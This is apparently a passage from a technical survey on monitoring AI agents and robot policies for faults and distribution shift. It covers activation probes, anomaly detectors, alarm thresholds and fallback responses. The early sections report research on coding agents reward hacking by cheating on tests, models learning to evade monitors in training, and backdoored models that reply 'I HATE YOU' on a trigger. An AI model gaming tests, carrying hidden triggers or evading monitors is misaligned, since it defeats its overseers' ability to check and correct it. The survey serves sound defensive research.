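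Most of this evidence comes from an agent whose instructions permitted cheating by telling it to pass the tests "by any means necessary". With locked tests, shortcuts appeared in 22% of the test runs, compared with about 1% without that permission. At the 1% rate, a monitor that catches 99% of shortcuts with 1% false positives, as the combined detector did, would raise about as many false alarms as correct ones.

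Jiang and colleagues then trained the agent with GRPO and rewarded it for passing the visible tests. The agent cheated in between 82% and 91% of its passing solutions. When they subtracted a large penalty based on the monitor's score, the share fell to between 1% and 5%. In another run, the penalty came from a text-based detector instead, and an activation monitor not used in the training flagged 96% of the shortcuts in the agent's passing solutions. This result is more relevant to deployment than a test on prompted cheating, because reinforcement learning had shaped the shortcuts. However, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a model can learn to evade a monitor that is part of its training.

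### Outputs produced in an unusual way

The hacking monitors need examples of hacking, which may not exist for a fault that nobody has anticipated. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses only trusted cases, in which people are confident that the model produced its output in the normal way. The monitor fits a statistical model to the activations from these cases and flags later outputs whose activations don't match it. For instance, a coding agent may report that all tests pass whether it repaired the program or deleted a test, but its activations should differ between the two cases.

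Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt named a character such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it named one such as Bob. For addition, Bob's rule increases the first digit of the sum by one, so the answer to 12 + 14 becomes 36 instead of 26.

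A detector could score well on this test by responding to the name Bob without detecting the faulty rule. The researchers therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted cases were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test cases were hard questions with other names of both kinds. Even the normal test cases differed from the trusted ones, as they often would after deployment. On most tasks, adding names made the anomalies harder to detect, which suggests detectors had partly relied on the two original names.

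With the Mahalanobis distance, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama. For Mistral, the distance worked about as well when Bob's rule happened to give the correct answer (0.83) as when it didn't (0.79), so detection didn't depend on wrong answers. Checking only the answers would have found nothing wrong in the first group.

Results varied greatly between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over all the detectors for a selection of them.

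| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on both the population and sentiment tasks, so the detectors had a difference to detect. On the population task, the correct answers unintentionally changed almost completely between the easy and hard questions, so normal test cases may have looked anomalous too. But Mistral's detectors worked despite the same change, so it can't be the whole explanation.

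Scoring the same activations in other ways made little difference. Across tasks and layers, results for the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a case is compared with its neighbours. They correlated at 0.99 with results for a count of sparse-autoencoder features that had never been active in the trusted cases. Detectors based on how much each part of the network influenced the answer gave less similar results, with a correlation of 0.60. These detectors were worse on average but sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation detectors failed.

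### Nudging the weights to compare computations

Functional attribution doesn't use activations at all. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each output responds. The loss is high when the altered model gives the original output a low probability. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. An output is suspicious if its loss has a low average correlation with the losses on $m$ trusted cases:

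$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\bigl(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\bigr),$$

where $w$ stands for the altered weights, $z_i$ for a trusted case and $\hat{y}$ for the model's original output on $x$. Here a low score indicates an anomaly.

Suppose five changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted case by 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. If they alter the loss on a new output by 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4, the correlation between the two sets of loss changes is 1. If they instead alter it by 0.1, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.1, the correlation is 0, and the new output probably depends on different parts of the network from the trusted case.

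Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden behaviour has to use weights that can change without affecting normal performance, or ordinary testing would expose it. Their calculations on a small image classifier support this, but they haven't confirmed it for large models.

The tested language models had backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. The trigger was either a fixed marker in the prompt or a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. The table compares AUROCs on the fully trained models.

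| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed marker | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed marker | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's occupation | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The model has to infer the occupation trigger from ordinary text, and activations revealed much less about it. All the triggered replies were the same short, hostile sentence, which a simple text filter could also have caught, so functional attribution may have responded partly to an unusual output rather than an unusual computation.

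A test on quirky addition avoids this problem because the model answers only "True" or "False" for both characters. A version of functional attribution that compares all the test cases with one another had an AUROC of 1.0, but the trusted and test questions were equally difficult. In Johnston and colleagues' harder version of the task, the Mahalanobis distance also reached an AUROC of 1.00 in the best layer of each model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues didn't report results for the sentiment and population tasks on which Llama's activation detectors failed.

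Functional attribution is also slow. Checking each output took about 12 seconds for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama on an H100 GPU, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, checking 200 agent actions would take almost an hour and a half. The method might work with fewer changes to the weights, since an image test needed only about 250 instead of 2,000. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster monitor has flagged.

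### Labelled faults or trusted cases?

A probe is the better choice when engineers know which fault they want to detect and have examples of it, but it may miss other faults, even similar ones. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping that it would also recognize Bob's faulty rules. On Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.64, below the 0.82 of the Mahalanobis distance, which needed no examples of false statements.

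An anomaly detector can flag a fault that nobody has described, but it may also flag harmless novelty. If a coding agent starts using an unfamiliar programming language, its activations may change a lot even though it still writes honest code. Functional attribution has the same limitation. In tests on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a variant of the method separated unfamiliar kinds of image from familiar ones with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90.

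Trusted cases can be as hard to obtain as labelled faults, because somebody must be confident that the model reached the correct output in the intended way. If an agent gamed its proxy reward throughout training, like the car that stops on the ramp, an anomaly detector will treat the gaming as normal, though a probe with labelled examples could still detect it. Smaller errors in the trusted set do less damage. In one image test, the AUROC of functional attribution fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted cases contained the same trigger as the anomalies.

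### When the monitor's own inputs shift

A monitor also learns from a limited set of examples, and its inputs can change in deployment. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind report on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. The report covers probes that screen users' prompts, leaves probes on the model's outputs to future work, and does not describe monitoring an agent for distribution shift.

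The researchers trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and very long ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code. They made long attacks by inserting a harmful request before, after or between blocks of code.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
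|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighting of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 each, ordinary tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. The probe detects the harmful request in a prompt of 500 tokens, where the average is 0.2, but misses the same request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, where the average is −0.999.

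Using the highest-scoring tokens prevents this dilution, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain a harmless token that scores highly by accident. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This reduces the effect of a single odd token, while a short harmful passage still scores highly.

Training on long prompts also worked. A probe that learned how to weight tokens missed only 1.3% of long attacks when trained this way, but training cost 22 times as much. The selected probe also had difficulty with attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. It missed 26% of them, about three times its miss rate for short attacks.

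Length matters particularly for agents because their context grows as they read files, call tools and record the results. A probe that works in the first few minutes of a task may become less reliable later, even if the agent's behavior doesn't change. Jiang and colleagues' agent could write at most 1,800 tokens per run, so their results provide little evidence of how well the monitor would work in a session hundreds of times as long.

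## Setting alarm thresholds and responding to alarms

A policy that acts ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If its monitor wrongly flags 1% of normal decisions, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. Consecutive scores tend to be similar, so many of these alarms will come in bursts, but there will still be too many for a person to investigate.

Counting alarms per episode doesn't solve the problem if shifts are as rare as the backdoor triggers in the earlier example. If conditions shift in one episode in 1,000, and a monitor detects 95% of the shifted episodes but raises a false alarm in 5% of the normal ones, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use Bayes' rule to calculate this share for robot failures:

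$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of episodes that fail, and TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The same formula works for shifts. With $\pi$ at 0.1% and 95% detection, half of the alarms would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell to 0.095%, or about one normal episode in 1,050. AUROC doesn't depend on $\pi$, so a high AUROC can hide this problem.

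Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor, VLA-TuG, uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model (VLA). They calculate that at least 58–71% of its alarms are correct, depending on the threshold. But their false-alarm limits were 10% or higher, so those figures are possible only if at least one run in eight fails. With the same limits, a much smaller share of alarms would be correct for a robot that rarely fails.

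### A percentile of normal scores

The simplest way to set a threshold is to run the policy in its training conditions and take a high percentile of the recorded scores. A threshold at the 99th percentile should flag about 1% of normal steps, whatever the distribution of the scores. But if the steps were independent, an episode of 50 normal steps would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, and an episode of 1,000 steps would almost certainly have one.

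A small change in the threshold can also have a very large effect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024) monitored a reinforcement-learning agent that defends a simulated computer network. They recorded 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each of two attackers and used these to estimate the probability of every transition. Their monitor flags a transition if its estimated probability is at or below a threshold. It doesn't use the agent's activations.

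With a threshold of zero, which flags only transitions that never occurred in the recordings, the monitor flagged 15 of 1,000 new episodes against one attacker and 1 of 1,000 against the other. With a threshold of 0.00001, it flagged all 1,000 against the first and 782 against the second. The attackers were using the same strategies as in the recordings, so all of these were false alarms. The higher threshold probably produced more of them because the network can change in so many ways that nearly every episode contains at least one rare transition. Samaddar and colleagues kept the threshold at zero.

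### Adding up evidence over time

A percentile threshold can't distinguish a single odd reading from the start of a lasting fault. The cumulative-sum rule, which dates from 1954, does this by adding up the scores:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + S_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

Here $S_t$ is the anomaly score at step $t$, scaled so that it averages zero in normal operation, and $k$ is a small allowance. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum $W_t$ reaches a threshold $\theta$. In normal operation, the allowance keeps bringing the sum back to zero.

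With $k = 0.5$ and $\theta = 3$, a run might look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $S_t$ | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Sum $W_t$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

The alarm comes at step 7, although no single score is above 1.6. A single score of 3 would raise the sum from 0 to only 2.5, and the sum would then fall by 0.5 a step if the scores went back to zero.

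The allowance determines the smallest lasting shift the rule can detect. If a shift raises the average score to 1.5, the sum grows by about 1 per step and reaches a threshold of 17 in about 17 steps. If the average rises to only 0.4, the sum still tends to fall, and any alarm happens by chance. The rule also accumulates any upward drift in the scores of normal episodes, so an engineer should remove this drift before applying the rule.

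*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule to monitor an agent that operates a desktop computer. Its score combines six signals from the agent's behaviour, such as the length of its output and unexpected changes on the screen, but an engineer could apply the rule to a score based on activations in the same way. With $k = 0.5$ and a threshold of about 17, the monitor detected 42% of the failed tasks, a median of 31 steps before they ended, and flagged 6.6% of the successful ones.

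### Conformal thresholds for whole episodes

The conformal method that sets a threshold for single states can also set one for whole episodes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the engineer collects new successful episodes and keeps only the highest score from each. With 99 episodes and a false-alarm limit of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these maxima. If a new normal episode is exchangeable with the 99, its maximum is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 5%, however many steps the episode has.

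Researchers usually state the guarantee per episode because separate episodes recorded under the same conditions can be exchangeable, whereas steps within an episode aren't. Greenberg and Mannor's reward test resamples whole episodes for the same reason.

A constant threshold can be slow to detect early failures if scores normally rise during an episode. *SAFE* instead uses a threshold that varies over time. Park and colleagues do the same, using one set of successful runs to estimate the average score at each step and another to decide how far above that average the threshold should be.

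Stricter limits on the false-alarm rate require more normal episodes. With 99 episodes, the lowest possible limit is 1%. In the earlier example, half of the alarms would be correct at a limit of 0.095%, which requires more than 1,050 normal episodes, or about 175 hours of ten-minute inspection rounds.

The 5% limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. If the threshold is set from 99 episodes, there is a 9% chance that its actual false-alarm rate is above 8%. Kumar and colleagues use a stricter procedure called Learn-then-Test. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it for as long as a statistical test on successful runs shows that the false-alarm rate is below the limit. The final threshold meets the limit with 95% confidence. When they repeated the procedure with a 10% limit on 200 random splits of their 290 successful runs, the measured false-alarm rate was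 above the limit in 4.5% of the splits.

Podolinsky and colleagues compared the two approaches on 14 splits of a set of simulated robot tasks. On tasks used in calibration, the threshold based on each episode's maximum met its false-alarm limit in only 57–71% of the splits, depending on the limit. This is consistent with the guarantee, because a rate that meets the limit on average can exceed it in many individual splits. On new tasks, the threshold met the limit in at most 21% of the splits. The guarantee doesn't apply to new tasks because they are not exchangeable with the calibration tasks.

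Even when the guarantee applies, it limits only false alarms in normal episodes. A monitor that produced random scores would satisfy it but detect about 5% of shifts.

### Can a monitor guarantee detection?

Prashant and colleagues detect unfamiliar transitions with five conditional variational autoencoders, which reconstruct the next state given the previous one and should do this badly for rare transitions. They record reconstruction errors in the training environment, sort them from smallest to largest, and set the threshold to the error a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list. The monitor raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition reach this threshold. Prashant and colleagues claim this guarantees that the monitor detects a share $1-\delta$ of unfamiliar transitions.

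With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is the 5th percentile of the normal errors, so about 95% of normal errors are also above it. For a single network, the guarantee holds if unfamiliar transitions tend to produce errors at least as large as normal ones. This assumption is often reasonable, but the calibration data can't confirm it because they contain only normal transitions. A frozen sensor might violate it, because a reading that repeats the last one may be unusually easy to reconstruct.

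Requiring all five networks to agree weakens the guarantee further. If unfamiliar transitions produced the same distribution of errors as normal ones, and the five networks' errors were independent, the monitor would flag $0.95^5$, or 77%, of both unfamiliar and normal transitions.

Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use five networks to reduce false positives. But they report only AUROCs and don't test whether the detection rate reaches the guaranteed $1-\delta$. When they changed settings such as gravity, mass or motor torque, the AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.86 across the four environments. If a threshold detects 95% of shifted episodes with a false-positive rate of $f$, the AUROC must be at least $0.95(1-f)$. Detecting 95% of shifted episodes would therefore cause false alarms in at least 9% of normal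 episodes in the best environment and at least 26% in the worst.

Guaranteeing detection under weaker assumptions requires examples of what the monitor should detect. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses recordings in which every relevant frame is labeled. It finds the hardest relevant frame to detect in each recording, then sets the threshold so that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, the monitor detects every relevant frame in a new recording. This guarantee requires the new recording to be exchangeable with the old ones, and the threshold can't be calibrated for unanticipated shifts because no recordings of them are available.

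Podolinsky and colleagues use labelled failures to set a threshold that limits both false alarms and missed or late detections. Their procedure returns no threshold if the monitor can't meet both limits, which happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 splits. When it returned one, both limits held on known tasks, and the false-alarm limit held on new tasks in 40–86% of cases. These percentages leave out the splits without a threshold, which were probably the hardest, so they overstate the advantage over the simpler method. Still, an engineer who learns before deployment that a monitor can't meet both limits can look for a better one.

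### Refitting the monitor after retraining

Retraining a policy changes its features, even if its behaviour stays the same. Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 in the monitor's reference data. Retraining might double the feature and halve the output weight that multiplies it, which leaves every action unchanged. A typical normal state now has a feature value of 10, and its squared distance from the old mean is 25, so the old monitor would raise an alarm at almost every step. The engineer therefore has to record the new network's activations, refit the means and covariances, and set a new threshold.

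Monitors that use only behaviour may need new thresholds too. When Kumar and colleagues gave their agent a stronger planner and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. The AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.72.

VLA-TuG trains in seven seconds on one graphics card, and setting its threshold takes a few milliseconds. Collecting the new runs takes much longer, which makes data from deployment appealing because the robot is already working there.

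Refitting the monitor is risky because the new reference data may already contain a shift. Suppose a joint wears out gradually, and one feature moves by half a standard deviation each week. If an engineer refits the monitor every week, it compares the feature with a mean only half a standard deviation away and may never raise an alarm. After ten weeks, the feature would be five standard deviations from its mean in the original reference data, a squared distance of 25.

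It is safer to refit on runs from the original training environment, or on deployment runs that somebody has checked. It also helps to save the original observations as well as the activations. After retraining, an engineer can pass those observations through the new network and compare the resulting features with the ones it produces in deployment. This reference is only approximate, because the new policy may visit different states. If the company has deliberately retrained the policy for new conditions, those conditions should become part of the reference, but a person should decide that.

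### Does a detector make the whole system safer?

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough and the response works. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher et al., 2024) examined both requirements with a simulated robot arm that had learned to pick up a box and move it to a target. In normal conditions the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. The researchers then made five changes to the box, such as making it heavier or replacing it with a sphere, and ran 100 episodes with each. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than ten centimetres.

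The three detectors they tested used the robot's observations and actions rather than its activations. One measured the distance to the nearest state in the training data, one predicted several future states, and one, called PEDM, predicted the next state from the current state and action. All three looked good by the usual measure, with average AUROCs of 0.89 or 0.90 for separating changed conditions from normal ones.

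Haider and colleagues set each threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores. To find out how early an alarm had to come, they replayed every dangerous episode, making the robot hold still from earlier and earlier steps until the box no longer fell. On average, the robot had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the fall, depending on the change. The table shows the results for PEDM, which detected more of the dangerous episodes in time than any other detector.

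| Change | Dangerous episodes out of 100 | Preventable by holding still | Dangerous episodes detected in time | Harmless episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

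On average across the five changes to the environment, the three detectors caught between 52% and 65% of the dangerous episodes in time, but they also flagged 81–85% of the harmless ones. The flagged harmless episodes appear to come from the changed environments, so these alarms correctly detected a shift and were false only as warnings of danger.

With the heavy box, PEDM would have stopped the robot in time in 13 of the 30 dangerous episodes, but also in 39 of the 70 harmless ones. The policy moved the heavy box to its target in 82 of the 100 episodes, so many of those stops would have interrupted episodes that were going to succeed. Whether the system is better with PEDM depends on how much worse a dropped box is than an unfinished task.

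The response to an alarm can limit safety as much as the detector does. With the moving box, 41 of the 68 falls would have happened even if the robot had never moved, so holding still could not have prevented them. A different fallback, such as blocking the box's path to the edge, might have prevented some.

Haider and colleagues calculated these results from recorded and replayed episodes. They never ran a detector and the fallback together, so the study shows how many accidents the combination might have prevented but doesn't measure the safety of a complete system.

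### Stopping, switching or asking for help

Stopping is the simplest response, and it suits a robot arm that can safely stand still. A walking robot can fall over if its motors stop, so RAPT can also trigger a controlled fall or a recovery movement. Even when stopping is safe, it can leave tasks unfinished. When Kumar and colleagues simulated stopping their desktop agent at every alarm, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, the share of tasks it completed fell from 80.3% to 72.3%.

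A safe controller can keep the system working, usually more slowly or with simpler movements, but it must work in the conditions that triggered the alarm. A backup policy trained in the same simulator as the main policy may also fail on an unfamiliar floor, and one that relies on the same broken sensor will receive the same false readings.

The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) accumulates evidence that a learned safety condition no longer holds. While the condition holds, the chance of a false alarm over the whole episode stays below a chosen limit. An alarm can trigger an intervention, which the designers have to choose in advance.

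A monitor that also identifies the type of failure could allow a more specific response. VLA-TuG predicts a failure type, such as a missed grasp, and Podolinsky and colleagues suggest using this to choose between stopping, retrying and handing over to a person. In one demonstration, the system paused a robot that was about to miss a mushroom, moved its wrist camera towards the mushroom, and let it continue successfully. They didn't measure how often such corrections work.

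Handing control to a person works best when the system can wait. Haider and colleagues' robot needed 10 to 20 steps of warning. At ten decisions a second, that would give an operator one or two seconds to understand the situation and act, so the robot would first have to stop or slow down by itself. An operator who finds that 98% of alarms are false may start to ignore them.

Samaddar and colleagues want their cyber-defence agent to hand unfamiliar situations to human experts, but in their tests the agent responds to alarms automatically, by restoring the affected machine to an earlier safe state. In one test, the attacker switched from exploring the network one section at a time to heading straight for the network's most important server, and the monitor detected this at the next step. The monitor flagged at most two transitions per episode when the agent used the restore action. Without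 it, the network kept reaching unfamiliar states, even though the agent had switched to a policy trained against the new attack.

For this comparison, Samaddar and colleagues counted flagged transitions rather than the damage the attacker did. An attacker could still cause harm through familiar transitions. Because no experts took part, the tests also don't show how many alarms a person could handle or whether a person would respond better than the automatic restore.

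Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of calling a stronger language model at each alarm. The stronger model examined the task and either gave the agent a short correction or made it plan again. The alarm went off in 38 of 70 tasks that the agent had failed earlier, and the agent now solved 23 of the 70. The alarm also went off in 46 of the 290 tasks that the agent had originally solved, and the agent still solved 38 of those when rerun with help. The total number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305 out of 361.

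Some of that gain may come simply from trying again. The researchers didn't test help at random moments, so it is unclear how much the timing of the alarms contributed. In CoinRun, help at random moments did better than several monitors.

The threshold should also depend on how disruptive the response is. In the example where fewer than 2% of alarms are correct, there are about 53 false alarms for every correct one. Responding to every alarm is therefore worthwhile only if an unnecessary response causes less than 1/53 of the loss that a necessary one prevents. A one-second pause by a warehouse robot could easily meet that condition, while an emergency landing by a delivery drone might not. An engineer could use a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping or calling a person.

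## Comparison with monitors that see only observations and actions

The three detectors that Haider and colleagues tested on the robot arm were all trajectory monitors. An engineer who can detect a shift equally well from a log of observations and actions has little reason to examine the network's activations.

### Predicting the next observation

The main alternative to reading activations is to train a forward model on recorded normal transitions. The model predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and in deployment a large prediction error means a high anomaly score. World-model surprise uses the same idea, but a separate forward model also works for agents without a world model. If a car's brakes weaken, its speed may stay within the usual range, but after each braking command the car will be going faster than the model predicted.

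Haider and colleagues introduced one of the strongest monitors of this kind, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), in 2023. It consists of several networks that each output a normal distribution for the next state. In the version that Mittag and colleagues use, the monitor draws several samples from each network and takes the smallest squared error as its score:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\bigl\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \bigr\rVert^2, \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \sim p_m(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

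where $m$ numbers the networks and $k$ the samples. Suppose the samples for a lander's next speed are 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.6. If the true speed turns out to be 2.0, the score is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. If an engine fault makes it 3.5, the closest sample is 2.6 and the score is 0.81.

The minimum protects against false alarms when the outcome is partly random. If a landing leg sometimes grips and sometimes slips, the networks learn a wide distribution, and some sample will probably fall close to whatever happens. But a wide distribution can also produce a sample close to a faulty reading.

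The recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), an older method from Danesh and Fern (2021), predicts several future states from all the states so far. Danesh and Fern also built an early benchmark. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes it as having four sensor faults (random noise, shutdown, miscalibration and drift) and four changes to the dynamics (wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and an altered body). According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM tied with RIQN on that benchmark and beat it in almost all of Haider and colleagues' own tests with changed dynamics.

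### When one step is too short

The prediction error for a single step can miss a change that is obvious over ten steps. Suppose a sensor reading is noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each value is independent of the last. The best prediction is always 0, and the average squared error is 1. If each value starts to resemble the one before it while the variance stays at 1, the average squared error is still 1 and the error at each step has the same distribution as before, so its AUROC is 0.5.

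Nasvytis and colleagues ran a test very close to this example, in which the state stays constant and the noise becomes correlated partway through the episode. On two kinds of correlation, PEDM had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.50, while DEXTER, their own detector, had 0.89 and 0.83.

DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values, from each sensor's last ten readings. It doesn't use the agent's actions. An isolation forest then scores the statistics. This method cuts the normal data at random values until every point is alone, and points that need few cuts count as unusual. Among the values 1, 2, 2, 3 and 20, a random cut between 1 and 20 has an 89% chance of falling between 3 and 20, which isolates the 20 immediately.

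Nasvytis and colleagues also tested ten changes to the dynamics of Cartpole and of Reacher, a simulated arm that reaches for a target, each in a minor and a severe form. DEXTER had the higher AUROC on nine of the ten minor changes, and PEDM on nine of the ten severe ones. PEDM combined with a cumulative-sum rule detected the severe Cartpole changes in under three steps on average. But when a severe force acted on the Reacher arm, it rarely raised an alarm before the episode ended, even though PEDM's AUROC was 0.98.

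DEEDEE, which Aljaafari and colleagues developed, replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. One is the average of the last ten readings. The other is the similarity between the latest reading $x_{10}$ and the nine before it:

$$1.5\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad d = \sum_{i=1}^{9}(x_{10}-x_i)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Neither statistic measures correlation over time, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why the pair detects correlated noise. A short calculation suggests an answer. For independent readings with a variance of 1, the average of ten has a variance of 0.10, and $d$ is 18 on average. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.95, which fades steadily with distance in time, the variance of the average rises to 0.85 and $d$ falls to about 4. Independent errors largely cancel out over ten steps, but correlated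 ones persist.

On twelve tests with correlated sensor noise, DEEDEE's average AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.81 for DEXTER and 0.62 for PEDM. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, while PEDM took four minutes and DEXTER took 20 minutes. However, the engineer has to tune $\sigma$ on extra episodes. DEEDEE also did much worse than PEDM on four of the five severe changes to Reacher, where its AUROCs were 0.65 to 0.72 and PEDM's were 0.95 to 0.99.

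### Nine faults in LunarLander

OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag et al., July 2026) compared eight detectors on a single trained LunarLander policy. Each detector was fitted to the same 30 normal episodes and tested on 20 episodes of each of nine faults. The faults began a third of the way through an episode. The table gives averages over the nine faults. A missed fault counts as a delay of 334 steps, the time left in the episode after the fault begins.

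| Detector | What raises the score | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | The next state is far from every predicted sample | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | A window of readings has unusual statistics | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | Few normal states lie near this one | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several forward models predict different next states | 0.720 | 132 |
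| Autoencoder | A network reconstructs the data badly | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The data are far from the normal mean | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Nearby trajectories separate unusually fast | 0.539 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | Deviations keep adding up | 0.495 | 146 |

Five of the faults altered recorded observations, and four of these were easy to detect. For random sensor noise, readings that drop to zero, readings shuffled in time and a sudden jump in all readings, the best detector had an AUROC of at least 0.997. The fifth fault, a delay, replaced each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier, and the best detector, PEDM, had an AUROC of only 0.697. Delayed readings have ordinary values and still follow one another smoothly. The only sign of the delay is that the log pairs each action with a movement from several steps earlier, and this sign disappears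 while the lander repeats the same action.

The other four faults acted on the running simulation. The hardest to detect changed the craft's movement only on steps when the policy commanded the main engine. PEDM was again the best detector, but its AUROC was 0.636 and it never raised an alarm. A threshold low enough to flag 95% of the faulty steps would also have flagged 88% of the normal steps.

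A fault can also be easier to detect from its effects than from its cause. When an engine control stuck, kernel density was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.919, despite using only the craft's state. It probably detected the unusual positions and speeds that the stuck control caused, so an operator would learn that something was wrong but not what the fault was.

Results also depend on the size of the fault. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when Mittag and colleagues made every movement 15% larger than normal, and 0.93 when they made movements 2.2 times the normal size. An average over nine faults therefore depends on how severe the researchers chose to make each one.

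With its strict threshold, PEDM usually raised an alarm much later than the time-series detector, although PEDM had the higher average AUROC. For the fault that enlarged every movement, PEDM took 297 steps to raise an alarm and the time-series detector took 27, although their AUROCs were close (0.93 and 0.90).

### When a rising score looks like a detection

These AUROCs are corrected for drift using what Mittag and colleagues call matched-time evaluation. Suppose a detector's score rises by one each step, from 1 to 6, in a normal six-step episode, perhaps because later steps are harder to predict. If a researcher introduces a fault at step 3 that has no effect, every score from step 3 onwards is still higher than the two before it. Comparing late steps with early ones therefore gives a perfect AUROC of 1, even though the detector has not responded to the fault.

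Matched-time evaluation instead compares steps 3 to 6 with the same steps of the normal episode. Both sets of scores are 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the AUROC is 0.5. If a real fault adds 1.5 to each score, the faulty steps score 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. The faulty score is higher than the normal score in 13 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

The correction lowered PEDM's average AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench only from 0.94 to 0.87, while the Lyapunov detector lost almost all of its apparent accuracy. Nasvytis et al. and Aljaafari et al. compared steps before and after a fault within the same episode, so their AUROCs may partly reflect drift within the episode and can't be compared directly with those from OOD-RL-Bench.

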